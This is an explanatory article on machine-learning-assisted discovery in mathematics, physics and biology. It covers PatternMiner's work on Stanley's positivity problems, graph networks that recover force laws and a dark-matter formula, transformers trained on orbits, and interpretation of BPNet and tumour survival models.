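From these clues the mathematicians devised the scaffolding map, which starts at the peaks of a path and works outwards and downwards. In effect, it lists the steps by the height at which they end, from highest to lowest, going from right to left at each height. For example, the path UUDUDD reaches heights 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The steps ending at height 2 give UU, those ending at height 1 give DDU, and the one ending at height 0 gives D, so the output is UUDDUD.

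Huang and colleagues prove that this procedure agrees with the zeta map for paths of every length, after reversing the result and swapping ups and downs. If the procedure is new, it meets the three tests for an extracted concept. They believe it is new, but the novelty may be modest, because an older description of the inverse, the sweep map, also sorts steps by height.

The small network does not carry out the scaffolding map exactly, and the researchers call its version "fuzzy". They note that even small models may learn different internal solutions when trained from different random starts. *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025), an earlier paper on the same work, reports perfect accuracy in several runs, so accuracy alone would not reveal such differences.

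### Searching for rules without a small network

Language models can now look for such rules directly. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents 29 open problems in which the goal is to find a simple rule that explains a family of polynomials or an identity. A typical task is to find a way of scoring Dyck paths so that the number of paths with each score matches a polynomial's coefficients. The language-model agents receive code and computed examples but choose their own search strategy. OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to several problems, which mathematicians still have to verify.

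A rule can match the data exactly without explaining why a polynomial has its coefficients. For example, if the polynomial requires three paths to have a score of 2, a program can pick any three and assign them that score. Experts told Cainelli and colleagues that they knew of no formal test that separates natural rules from arbitrary ones, so a language model screens the candidates and a mathematician makes the final judgement.

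### How PatternMiner works

Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *PatternMiner*, combine a language model with the procedure that Davies and colleagues followed by hand. A person supplies a broad mathematical objective, limits on time and computation, and some suggested reading. The language model then chooses a narrower prediction task, generates examples with mathematical software, and trains a small model on them, which can be anything from a single-threshold rule to a transformer. The language model then compares the small model's held-out accuracy with a baseline.

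It interprets a small decision tree or linear model by examining its thresholds or coefficients. For a small neural network, it looks for a property shared by inputs with similar activations, then checks this with probes or by replacing activations from one input with those from another.

It then states a conjecture, compares it with the literature and searches for counterexamples, which can become training data for another round. It can attempt a proof at any point, and every proof undergoes adversarial review.

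Zeng and colleagues applied the system to five problems from a 2000 survey by the combinatorialist Richard Stanley. The problems concern numbers known or suspected never to be negative, and in most, the goal is to find what those numbers count.

| Problem | What the small models contributed | New theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Schubert structure constants, which count nested subspaces meeting given conditions | Clues to two known conditions for a constant to be zero | A limit on tests for zeros, and an inequality that settles two recent conjectures |
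| Kronecker coefficients, which describe products of representations | Clues to known inequalities and bounds | None |
| Row sums in character tables of symmetric groups | A matching rule that failed on new cases | A formula and an algorithm for certain families |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig coefficients | Two rules that failed on new cases | Restrictions on a possible counterexample |
| Monomial immanants, which generalise determinants | A classifier not used in the proof | Non-negative coefficients in a wider family of cases |

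PatternMiner proved new theorems related to four of Stanley's problems but did not fully solve any of them. Most of the theorems came from algebra and direct computation. For example, the positivity result for immanants rests on a symbolic argument, supported by a check of 776,891 coefficients, and the classifier was used to answer a separate question.

The first Schubert theorem relied most on the trained models. Transformers pointed to a known condition that forces some constants to be zero. The system used this and other conditions to set aside easy zeros and search for harder ones. It found zeros that a test could detect only by keeping more and more of the dimensions in the problem. These examples led to a construction for every n ≥ 5 that proves no fixed number of dimensions is enough.

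### The result on Kazhdan–Lusztig coefficients

The agent studied the combinatorial invariance conjecture rather than Stanley's question about what the coefficients count. It trained one-threshold rules to predict whether terms in a recurrence were positive or zero. The two best rules classified 30 of 33 terms correctly, compared with 17 for always giving the more common answer. The agent then found two more terms that had the same values of the chosen features but different labels, so neither rule could be right.

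It turned to algebra instead. A September 2026 revision of the paper by Esposito and colleagues had established the conjecture for symmetric-group intervals of length up to 12, so the agent looked at length 13. Suppose two such intervals have the same shape but different polynomials. The agent proved that the difference must be

Δ(q² − 9q³ + 36q⁴ − 84q⁵ + 126q⁶)

for some whole number Δ. Since the polynomials have no negative coefficients, one of them must have a coefficient of at least 126 at q⁶. The agent also showed that, after deleting entries that do not affect the interval, the permutations have at most 12 numbers. An earlier computation had found that this top coefficient never exceeds 28 for permutations of 11 or fewer. A counterexample would therefore have to appear in S12.

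A second argument is that, for such a counterexample, the coefficient must fall from at least 126 to zero in at most 26 steps of the recurrence, so at least one step must lower it by 5 or more. Proving that no step lowers it by more than 4 would settle the conjecture for length 13, but the agent only conjectured this bound and did not prove it.

Zeng and colleagues write that OpenAI's manuscript has since resolved the whole conjecture, which would make these restrictions unnecessary. But the proof is still unconfirmed.

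### Whether the small models helped

As a baseline, the researchers gave each of two language models 15 minutes per problem and did not let them use the PatternMiner workflow or train a predictor. The models mostly found formulas for special cases, while PatternMiner tended to find more general statements. But PatternMiner had far more time, with 205 research sessions across the five problems, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

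Two better-matched experiments used the Schubert problem. In the first, two agents had the same data and tools and one hour each, but only one had instructions to train and use a small model. Both found zeros that required four, five and six dimensions to detect. The agent with the small model needed 78, 784 and 2,953 queries respectively, while the other needed 438, 7,112 and 18,591. The researchers chose this measure after seeing interim progress, which weakens the result.

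The second experiment tested whether interpreting a model helps an agent write a better rule. Two agents saw the same predictions from a trained transformer, but only one also saw how those predictions changed when the output of each attention head was replaced. Each agent then wrote a mathematical rule for choosing a move that keeps a Schubert constant positive. On 249 unseen pairs of examples, the rule from the agent that saw the attention-head results was right for both members of 214 pairs, compared with 174 for the rule written from predictions alone. This is direct evidence that looking inside a model can lead to a better rule, but each condition had only one session, so some of the difference could be luck.

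Other forms of interpretation added little. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations in terms of a few learned features, to look for features that identify zeros. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its best feature scored 0.9854, while the best random combination of the same activations scored 0.9855.

### How much of the expert's part it replaces

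Davis says the original permutation project needed expert knowledge for certain tasks, and PatternMiner can do some version of all of them. This could save mathematicians a lot of work, especially on problems where software can generate many examples and quickly test a guess.

Its judgement is less reliable. In the Schubert study it kept looking for zeros that required five, then six, then seven dimensions, until the researchers told it to seek a general construction. It also trained a classifier whose answer changed when two permutations swapped places, although the constant it was predicting does not depend on their order. In the Kronecker study it misapplied a published theorem because it missed some of the conditions.

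People also chose the five problems and set the objectives. They still have to decide which of the resulting theorems are valuable and check the proofs, since the paper does not report any verified in Lean.

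## Physics: replacing a trained network with a formula

In most of the mathematical cases, people got a few clues from analysing a model and had to find the formula themselves. Physicists have partly automated finding the formula with symbolic regression, a search for a short formula. They apply it to separate parts of a trained network instead of to the raw measurements. This works best when each part does one physical job, such as computing the force between two bodies, so researchers usually design the network that way before training.

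### A network shaped like Newtonian mechanics

*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) observed that the steps of a graph network, like the one trained on Bruhat intervals, correspond to the steps of a force calculation. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general method. Each particle is a node. A small network called the message function takes the properties of two particles and returns a list of numbers, called the message. The graph network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and another small network, the update function, converts the total into the particle's acceleration. In Newtonian mechanics, the messages would be forces, their total would be the net force, and the update would divide by the particle's mass.

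Cranmer and colleagues tried this on simulations of four or eight particles with known force laws, including gravity, springs and electric charges. They trained the network only on accelerations, not forces, so its messages did not have to resemble forces.

### Why the parts are easier to fit

Two particles with charges 2 and 10 are 5 units apart. In suitable units, the force between them is 2 × 10/5² = 0.8. If the first particle has mass 4, it accelerates at 0.8/4 = 0.2.

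A search given only the charges, mass, distance and acceleration has to find the rule for the force and the rule for the motion together. With a billion candidate formulas for each rule, there are 10¹⁸ combinations. A trained graph network supplies the force as an intermediate value, so the search can look for each rule separately. It needs one formula that turns the charges and distance (2, 10 and 5) into the force (0.8), and another that turns the force and mass (0.8 and 4) into the acceleration (0.2). This reduces the search to two billion candidates in total.

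The advantage grows with the number of particles. In a group of six, each particle feels five forces in different directions. A formula for its acceleration needs a term for each force, while the formula for a single force stays the same. When Cranmer and colleagues ran a symbolic regression program directly on data from six bodies under gravity, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly.

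### Keeping the messages small

The intermediate numbers are useful only if they correspond to physical quantities. Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions of the network on eight simulations: charges, springs and two kinds of gravity, each in two and three dimensions. For each version, they used R² to measure how well the true forces explained the most active message components. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no fit.

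| Version of the network | Prediction error, 2D springs | R² with true forces, 2D springs | Force laws recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 message components, no penalty | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Only 2 or 3 components | 0.046 | 1.000 | 8 |
| 100 components, penalty on their size | 0.045 | 1.000 | 6 |
| 100 components, penalty on departing from random noise | 1.7 | 0.883 | 4 |

The first three versions predict the springs about equally well, so comparing their held-out accuracy would not have shown that the messages in the first are almost unrelated to forces.

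A short argument explains why small messages help. Suppose the update function U is always exactly right, and ignore mass. For a particle with one neighbour, U turns the message e₁ into the force F₁. For a particle with two neighbours, it must turn e₁ + e₂ into F₁ + F₂. Therefore

U(e₁ + e₂) = U(e₁) + U(e₂)

and U must be linear. If the message has only as many components as the force has dimensions, U can be inverted, so the message is the true force, possibly rotated or stretched. With 100 components there is room for many other encodings. The size penalty makes each component costly unless it improves the predictions, so most of them shrink to almost nothing. This lets researchers find the right number of components when they don't know it in advance.

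The next step is to record thousands of inputs and outputs of the message function and search for a formula. The program returns the best formula at each level of complexity, and the researchers pick the one where the error falls most steeply for the added length. In the two-dimensional simulation with a force proportional to 1/r, the error fell from 2.48 to 0.47 between complexity 14 and 16, and then only to 0.42 at 18. The rule therefore selects

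message ≈ (4.59·m₂·Δy − 15.5·m₂·Δx)/r²

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles. Since Δx/r and Δy/r only give a direction, the strength of the interaction is proportional to m₂/r, as it should be. The receiving particle's mass is absent because it cancels when the force is divided by that mass. With these two coefficients, the message measures the force along a tilted axis.

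The method failed to recover the law for charged particles when the network had the size penalty. The version with two or three components succeeded, as did a variant that adds up energies instead of forces. Cranmer and colleagues make no general claim about when the search will work.

### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues' last experiment was on a problem with no known answer. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe and gathers in clumps called halos. Cosmologists want to predict a halo's overdensity δ, the fraction by which the density at its centre exceeds the average. The data came from one simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos. The researchers linked halos within 50 distance units of each other, where a unit is about 3 million light years, and trained a graph network with the size penalty to predict δ.

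Only one of the 100 message components stayed active. Its typical variation was about 0.01, and every other component varied by less than a millionth of that. Symbolic regression on the message and update functions gave

δᵢ ≈ C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃·Mᵢ)

eᵢ = sum over other halos j of (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆·distance)^C₇)

where M is a halo's mass and the C's are constants, which the researchers then refitted to the original data. The mean error was 0.0882. A formula designed by hand, which adds up the mass within 20 distance units, had an error of 0.121, and predicting the same value for every halo gave 0.421. Without using mass at all, the method found a similar formula based on the halos' relative speeds. It had an error of 0.120, which could be useful because astronomers can observe speeds more directly.

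Although the new formula looks different from the old one, it also, in effect, adds up the mass within a radius. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's contribution is almost constant up to a certain distance and then drops sharply, from 90% to 10% of its full value as the distance grows by about a quarter. Unlike the old formula, the new one has a radius fitted to the data and adjusts the total for the halo's own mass. It also has seven fitted constants, compared with three in the hand-designed formula, which gives it some advantage.

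In a second, more demanding test, Cranmer and colleagues removed the dense halos (those with δ above 1), about a fifth of the data, and repeated the procedure on the rest. They obtained the same form of equation. The formula was less accurate than the network on the halos used for training, with an error of 0.0811 compared with 0.0634, but more accurate on the dense halos, where its error rose only to 0.0892 while the network's rose to 0.142.

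The formula is clear, and the researchers describe it as new to cosmology. The evidence for it so far comes from only one simulation at one moment in cosmic time, and they left most of its physical interpretation to later work.

### Gravity and masses from solar-system orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tested a similar design on a well-known law, so that they could judge whether it found the right answer. They took the orbits of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from a NASA database, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first 30 years and kept the last three for validation.

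The researchers did not give the network the masses. Each body had one number that training adjusted along with the weights. The network divided the total message by this number to get the acceleration, so the number played the role of mass. The researchers fixed the Sun's value at 1, since the orbits determine only relative masses. They also built in Newton's third law by computing one message for each pair of bodies and giving it to one body and its negative to the other.

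The trained network predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2%, but small errors built up and its orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. Symbolic regression, after testing over a hundred million formulas, returned Newton's law:

F = −G·M₁·M₂·r/r³

The r in the numerator is the displacement between the bodies, and the r in the denominator is the distance between them, so the strength of the force is proportional to 1/distance². This formula predicted the orbits better than the network did.

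The masses learned with the network were also off, by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the message function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that barely affect any others, such as small moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on its neighbours.

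Lemos and colleagues say that they could recover the law only because they had built in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. They also chose coordinates and logarithmic scales that made the learning easier. The network had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance, but not that there are forces or how they cause motion. Their result is good evidence that the method can fill in a missing law within a known framework, but little evidence that it can find the framework.

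### New physics in a dusty plasma

A dusty plasma is an ionised gas that contains tiny solid grains, as in Saturn's rings. The grains pick up electrons and repel one another, but the surrounding gas weakens, or screens, the repulsion over a distance called the screening length. In the laboratory, ions stream down past each grain and gather below it in a wake of positive charge. This wake attracts other grains, so the force of grain A on grain B may not equal the force of B on A. Physicists expected such non-reciprocal forces in dusty plasmas but had no exact law for them.

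Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, floated between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, roughly 8 to 13 thousandths of a millimetre wide, in an argon plasma. A magnet under the particles stirred the ions and kept the spheres moving. The researchers tracked each sphere in three dimensions and modelled its horizontal acceleration as

acceleration = sum of pushes from other particles + push from the surroundings − γ × velocity

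where γ measures the drag of the gas. Three networks, trained together, supplied the three terms. The interaction network received the horizontal distance between two particles, their heights and a label for the size of each. The environment network received one particle's position and label, and the drag network received only the label. Since heavier particles float lower, a particle's average height served as its label.

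This interaction network assumes less than the network Lemos and colleagues used for the solar system, because it can return different forces for the two members of a pair. Their network makes every pair of forces equal and opposite, so it could not have represented non-reciprocal forces.

On held-out data, R² was between 0.991 and 0.996 in five experiments. As Yu and colleagues point out, this shows only that the three terms add up correctly, since an error in one could offset an error in another. They therefore calculated each particle's mass from the drag and again from the interactions. The two sets of masses agreed closely, although they came from different networks.

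The learned forces were non-reciprocal in the expected way. For two nearly identical particles at different heights, the force on one was about twice the force on the other at the shortest distance. One particle was attracted while the other was not when the difference in height was greater. The forces matched when the particles were at equal heights.

Two other findings contradicted common assumptions:

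- The screening length should depend only on the plasma. It actually grew with the size of the particles and varied by almost a factor of three between pairs.
- At a given height, a particle's charge should be proportional to its diameter, and therefore to the cube root of its mass. The data fitted charge ∝ massᵖ, with p between 0.30 and 0.80 and rising with gas pressure. A particle with eight times the mass should carry twice the charge, but at p = 0.8 it carries more than five times as much.

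Yu and colleagues obtained these results by fitting a standard formula for screened repulsion to the learned forces, not by symbolic regression. They read the charge and screening length from the fit. The formula showed systematic errors because it leaves out the wakes. The screening length from such a fit partly reflects the wake, and the researchers warn against treating it as a property of the plasma alone.

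To test whether the method created the anomalies, the researchers simulated particles that obeyed the standard assumptions and analysed them in the same way. The model recovered the correct masses and charges, which suggests that the unusual charges in the experiment are real. Earlier experiments on vibrating particles also found that the screening length increases with their size. The charge result has less independent support, and nobody has explained it. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are the obvious candidate explanation, but they should make p less than one third.

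Physicists thus learned new and fairly exact facts about dusty plasmas from the network, but not a new law. Another laboratory can test the relationship between charge and mass without using the network.

### A transformer that predicts orbits without Newton's law

All these networks had a part designated to represent a force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had no such part. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each sequence. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a symbol, much as a language model treats words.

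The predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on held-out systems. Even 100 steps ahead, their squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

Vafa and colleagues then asked how the network generalises from very little information. Under Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its current state (the relevant masses, positions and velocities). They made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, in which the answer was a simple function of this state, and fine-tuned (briefly retrained) a copy of the network on each. If the network relied on the state, each copy should give similar answers for two sequences in nearly the same state. But the copies often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones. They used a model that received the true state directly as the standard for good performance.

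The next test concerned the force itself. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five random samples. The search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

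F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. The same search on a simple model that used the true state found the correct law every time, so the search was capable of finding it.

### How strong the counterexample is

The comparison with the simple model is not entirely fair, because that model received the masses and the transformer had to infer them from the orbits. This is practically impossible for a light planet because, as Lemos and colleagues explain, its mass does not affect its own path, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by revealing the force at two points of each test orbit, since only the distance changes over the rest of the orbit. In the test on our own solar system, they also rescaled the forces within each orbit so that the planet's mass did not matter. They then trained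 another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other, and the search returned an incorrect formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. Missing information about mass therefore doesn't explain the whole failure.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, and they attribute this to "task-specific heuristics", or rules of thumb that work for one task and fail on others. But the five formulas are weak evidence for separate laws. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and test set, so the formulas may differ because no short formula fits the network's predictions well. Under either explanation, there is no formula to extract.

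Their experiments with the board game Othello give clearer evidence of a shortcut. They took networks trained to predict legal moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. A network trained only to predict the next move gains little from distinguishing two boards that allow the same moves.

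Orbits allow a similar shortcut. A planet subject only to the Sun's gravity follows an ellipse, and Kepler could use ellipses to predict planetary positions decades before Newton explained them with a force. A network given a long stretch of an orbit could, in principle, make predictions the same way. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) cite the transformer as a stark example of their view that interpretation reveals the model and not the world.

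Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from mid-2025 the positions in a few simulated orbits and the force at ten points in each orbit, then asked them to predict the remaining forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

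### Whether different training would help

Vafa and colleagues varied some of their training choices. Fixed time steps gave similar results. Using continuous coordinates instead of bins made the predictions worse, so they kept the bins.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that a transformer's built-in assumptions determine which model of the world it learns. It says three assumptions lead to the correct model: spatial smoothness (predicting coordinates as continuous numbers instead of bins), stability (training on noisy past positions, so that errors build up less) and temporal locality. It also reports that context length, or how much of the past the network receives as input, controls which model the network learns.

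Smoothness might matter because a network that treats bins as symbols starts with no information about which bins are close together. It has to learn from examples that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours. The bins may have improved the predictions while making the underlying geometry harder to learn.

Temporal locality means that the next position depends only on the recent past. For a short time step,

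next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only the last two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long arc, so it has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. A short context may therefore move the network from Kepler's solution towards Newton's.

If these results hold up, the failure that Vafa and colleagues found is specific to one way of training transformers. The added assumptions are also much weaker than the laws of motion that Lemos and colleagues built in. However, people still have to choose these assumptions, and in this case they already knew what the answer should be.

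The two papers describe the failure slightly differently. *From Kepler to Newton* says that gravitational forces did not emerge in the transformer's internal representations. Vafa and colleagues tested how the network behaved after fine-tuning, and it could fail those tests even if its activations encoded the force. To answer Vafa and colleagues directly, researchers would have to repeat the fine-tuning tests on a transformer trained with the new assumptions and check whether symbolic regression then returns Newton's law.

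## Naming patterns in DNA, tissue and faces

The networks in the physics and knot experiments received quantities that already had names, such as mass, charge and distance in the physics experiments. But a single letter of DNA or a single pixel has no meaning of its own. Attribution might give a high score to the 412th letter of one DNA sequence, which is part of a pattern that begins at letter 87 in the next sequence or is absent from it. Averaging the scores at each position, as Davies and colleagues did for each knot measurement, would therefore mix unrelated letters.

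Attribution on such data gives a researcher a list of places instead of variables. Someone then has to group the places that look alike, name what each group has in common, and test whether the name is right. The mathematicians working with permutation graphs faced a similar difficulty, but they could restore the labels and count types of swap. Nobody has a list of labels for every part of a tumour or a face that might matter.

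A project can stall at this point. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) mentions a network that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays better than clinicians could. The X-rays evidently show physical defects not yet understood in medicine, but the researchers could not isolate them.

### Predicting where proteins attach to DNA

DNA is a sequence made up of four kinds of chemical unit, or bases, written A, C, G and T. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help control which genes are active. Each favours certain short sequences, called motifs. Biologists already knew many motifs but understood much less about syntax, which is how the arrangement of motifs along the DNA affects binding.

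In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) studied four transcription factors, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, in mouse embryonic stem cells. They used an enzyme that trims the DNA until it reaches the attached protein, and counted where the trimmed pieces end, which gives a footprint accurate to a single base. They then trained a network, BPNet, to predict these counts from the DNA sequence. BPNet takes 1,000 bases, each encoded as three zeros and a one, and predicts a count at every base for each protein and each DNA strand. Earlier networks predicted only whether a protein was bound in a region, or an average signal over 100 to 200 bases.

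The data covered 147,974 regions, and the researchers held out three chromosomes for the final test. On those chromosomes, BPNet located the peaks of binding about as accurately as a repeat experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total binding in a region. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the measurements, compared with 0.94 between repeated experiments. The researchers had expected a gap, because total binding may depend on how the cell packs its DNA, or on sequences more than 1,000 bases long.

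### From scored bases to motifs

Avsec and colleagues scored the bases with DeepLIFT, which compares the prediction for a sequence with the prediction for a neutral reference and divides the difference among the bases. As with integrated gradients, the scores depend on the reference. The researchers chose an input of all zeros because it gave the best agreement with simulated mutations, in which they changed a base and recorded how the prediction changed. BPNet has 2,000 outputs for each protein, one per base on each strand, so the researchers summed each base's contributions to all of them, giving more weight to positions with more predicted binding.

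A second program, TF-MoDISco, picked out short stretches with high scores, aligned them and sorted them into clusters. For each cluster, it recorded how often each base occurred at each position and the average score of each base there. If every stretch in a cluster had a G in third place, but that G never affected the prediction, its frequency would be 100% and its average score would be close to zero.

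Of the 51 patterns the program found, 18 were unusually long, with nearly the same bases in every copy over more than 40 positions. Most of these lay in retrotransposons, virus-like sequences that have copied themselves around the genome. The copies still match along their whole length, but only short parts contribute to binding, and the score summary showed which parts these were. The other 33 patterns included near-duplicates, so the researchers selected 11 representatives by hand.

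Biologists already had names for many of the 11 motifs. Two matched the known motifs of Zic3 and Esrrb, proteins that BPNet had no binding data for. The researchers measured the binding of both proteins in new experiments and found a strong footprint for Zic3 and a more diffuse signal for Esrrb at their predicted sites. Five networks trained on different subsets of the data gave broadly the same motifs.

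Nanog's motif was less settled. In 2009, *A Biophysical Model for Analysis of Transcription Factor Interaction* noted that several published Nanog motifs did not resemble one another. Avsec and colleagues found three variants, all with the main footprint around the bases TCA. They found no sign that Nanog and Sox2 bind to the combined motif earlier researchers had proposed for them.

### The spacing around Nanog

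To study syntax, Avsec and colleagues ran simulated experiments on the trained network. They inserted one motif, A, into 128 random sequences and recorded the average height of its predicted footprint. They then added a second motif, B, at a chosen distance and measured the change:

effect of B on A = (h_AB − (h_B − h_0)) / h_A

Here h_AB is the height at A's site with both motifs present, h_A and h_B are the heights at the same site with only A's or only B's motif, and h_0 is the height with neither. The term in the inner brackets removes signal that spills over from B's footprint. If the four heights were 18, 10, 3 and 1, the effect would be (18 − 2)/10 = 1.6, so B would raise binding at A by 60%. The researchers repeated this for distances of up to 160 bases. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query.

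Predicted Nanog binding rose when another Nanog motif or a Sox2 motif was nearby, but the size of the effect went up and down with distance. The attribution scores around Nanog motifs rose and fell with the same period, 10.5 ± 0.3 bases. The DNA helix makes a full turn about every 10 to 11 bases, so two sites 21 bases apart, or two full turns, lie on the same side of the helix, while sites 16 bases apart lie on opposite sides. Nanog seems to bind better when the other motif is on the same side of the helix as its own.

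Avsec and colleagues offer two explanations for the spacing. Proteins on the same side of the helix might touch and stabilise each other. Alternatively, Nanog might attach to DNA wound around a nucleosome, the protein spool that packs DNA in cells. Only one side of the wound helix is exposed. The spacing rule is exact enough that researchers can test it without knowing which explanation is right.

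The rule also shows in the genome. The distances between Nanog motifs tend to be multiples of about 10.5 bases, and measured Nanog binding is higher on average at those distances. The spacing evidence is partly circular, because the researchers used BPNet's scores to decide which sequences counted as motifs, and a network that had learned the spacing would give higher scores to motifs that follow it. The binding evidence is stronger because it comes from the experimental signal.

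*MEPP* (2022) provides independent support. Its method finds motifs whose position relative to a site is related to how strongly a protein binds there. In more than three million sequences around Nanog motifs, it found that the positions of Sox2 motifs followed a period of about 10 bases. This pattern was harder to see in a plain count of Sox2 motifs at each position, which may help explain why earlier researchers, who looked for patterns that occur more often than chance, had missed it.

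Counting can also make a pattern look more important than it is. Avsec and colleagues looked at the most common 1% of distances between paired motifs and found that 83% came from one group of retrotransposons. These strict spacings are frequent because the sequences are copies of each other, so their frequency isn't evidence that the proteins need those distances.

### Testing the predictions by editing the genome

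In the simulations, a Sox2 motif helped Nanog bind, but a Nanog motif did not help Sox2 bind. To test whether this also happens in living cells, the researchers chose a region with one motif of each kind, about 120 bases apart. They used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to change two bases in one motif or the other, and grew three separate cell lines for each edit.

| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
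|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Footprint lost | Almost gone near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Footprint lost, nearby binding reduced |

BPNet had predicted all four results. They are good evidence for the direction of the effect in this region, and simulations across the genome show the same direction.

The edits destroyed motifs without moving them, so they did not test the spacing rule directly. A direct test would insert or delete about five bases between two intact motifs, putting them on opposite sides of the helix. If the rule is right, Nanog binding should fall, then recover when the insertion or deletion is extended to about ten bases.

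### How much of BPNet the motifs explain

The list of motifs does not contain everything that BPNet learned. The researchers used two kinds of linear model to predict published measurements of how DNA accessibility changes when cells lose Oct4 or Sox2. One used the activations in BPNet's final shared layer, and the other used only the motifs found in each sequence. The activations gave better predictions, so they must contain useful information that a simple sum over motifs leaves out.

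Some of that information may be syntax, since a linear sum over motifs can't represent a rule that depends on the distance between two of them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much would still be unnamed if someone added the spacing rules. The effect of network depth also suggests that syntax matters. Extra layers, which let BPNet combine bases that are farther apart, improved its predictions of Nanog in particular, and a single-layer version did not reveal the 10.5-base rhythm.

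### Later uses of the method

Later groups have used BPNet and a relative, ChromBPNet, which predicts how accessible each stretch of DNA is. *ChromBPNet* (2025) reports between 41 and 60 distinct motifs in each of five human cell lines, after merging similar patterns. The length of such a list depends partly on how researchers score and group the patterns. Before merging, scoring contributions to the total signal gave 26 to 47 motifs, while scoring contributions to its shape gave 49 to 114.

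The motifs a network learns also depend on what it is trained to predict. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (2025) trained one network to predict binding and another to predict accessibility in mouse stem cells. Both learned the expected motifs for Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and Zic3, but only the binding network learned the one for Nanog. This may be because the Nanog motif affects where Nanog attaches but has little effect on whether the DNA is open.

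Naming also remains uncertain where several proteins share a motif, so a person can give the wrong name to a sequence that the network identified correctly. *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* (2025) used ChromBPNet to find important sequences near a gene involved in immune cell development. It warns that proteins from the same family have very similar motifs, so experiments still have to show which protein attaches to each sequence.

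In two other studies, researchers used trained networks to suggest how motifs work together. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (2025) applied BPNet to five proteins in stem cells that form the placenta and found motifs that seem to work in combination. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026) trained separate networks on normal human immune cells and on cells without the protein MORC3. The researchers inserted between 1 and 35 copies of a motif into background sequences. Both networks predicted that the DNA would stay accessible with a few copies, but only the network for normal cells predicted that a large cluster would be less accessible. This difference suggests that MORC3 causes the reduced accessibility.

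### A tumour feature that a survival model scored highly

The bases in a DNA motif line up from one example to the next, but pieces of tissue have no such alignment, so grouping them takes a looser measure of similarity. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a network on microscope slides from patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer at one Austrian hospital. At these intermediate stages, doctors often find it hard to judge who needs more treatment.

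A first network marked the tumour on each slide. A second used square patches from that area, each about half a millimetre across, to compute one risk score per patient. The researchers trained it on each patient's survival time and whether the patient had died of the cancer, but nobody marked which patches indicated high risk. They developed the system with 3,652 patients and validated it on two groups of 1,239 and 738 patients who had not been used in development.

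The score's AUC, a measure of accuracy, is how often a patient who died of the cancer within five years had a higher score than one who did not. It was 0.698 in the first validation group and 0.686 in the second; guessing would give 0.5. Adding the score to a model based on standard clinical features raised that model's AUC by 0.055 in the first group and 0.038 in the second.

To find out what the network's risk scores depended on, the researchers first tried to reproduce them from the clinical features, such as age, tumour grade and how far the cancer had spread. They then sorted 100,000 tumour patches into 200 clusters, using a different network trained on ordinary photographs to detect whether two images look alike. For each patient, they recorded the percentage of patches in each cluster and checked how well these percentages reproduced the risk scores.

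| Inputs | Variation in risk scores explained, first group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical features | 18% | 18% |
| Ten selected clusters | 57% | 61% |
| All 200 clusters | 73% | 80% |

Three pathologists examined the ten selected clusters. Most of their descriptions used familiar terms, such as tumour grade and the maturity of the surrounding scar-like tissue. One cluster consisted partly of out-of-focus areas. It was clearly associated with lower risk in the first group, but the association was not statistically significant in the second. A cluster may therefore reflect slide preparation as well as disease.

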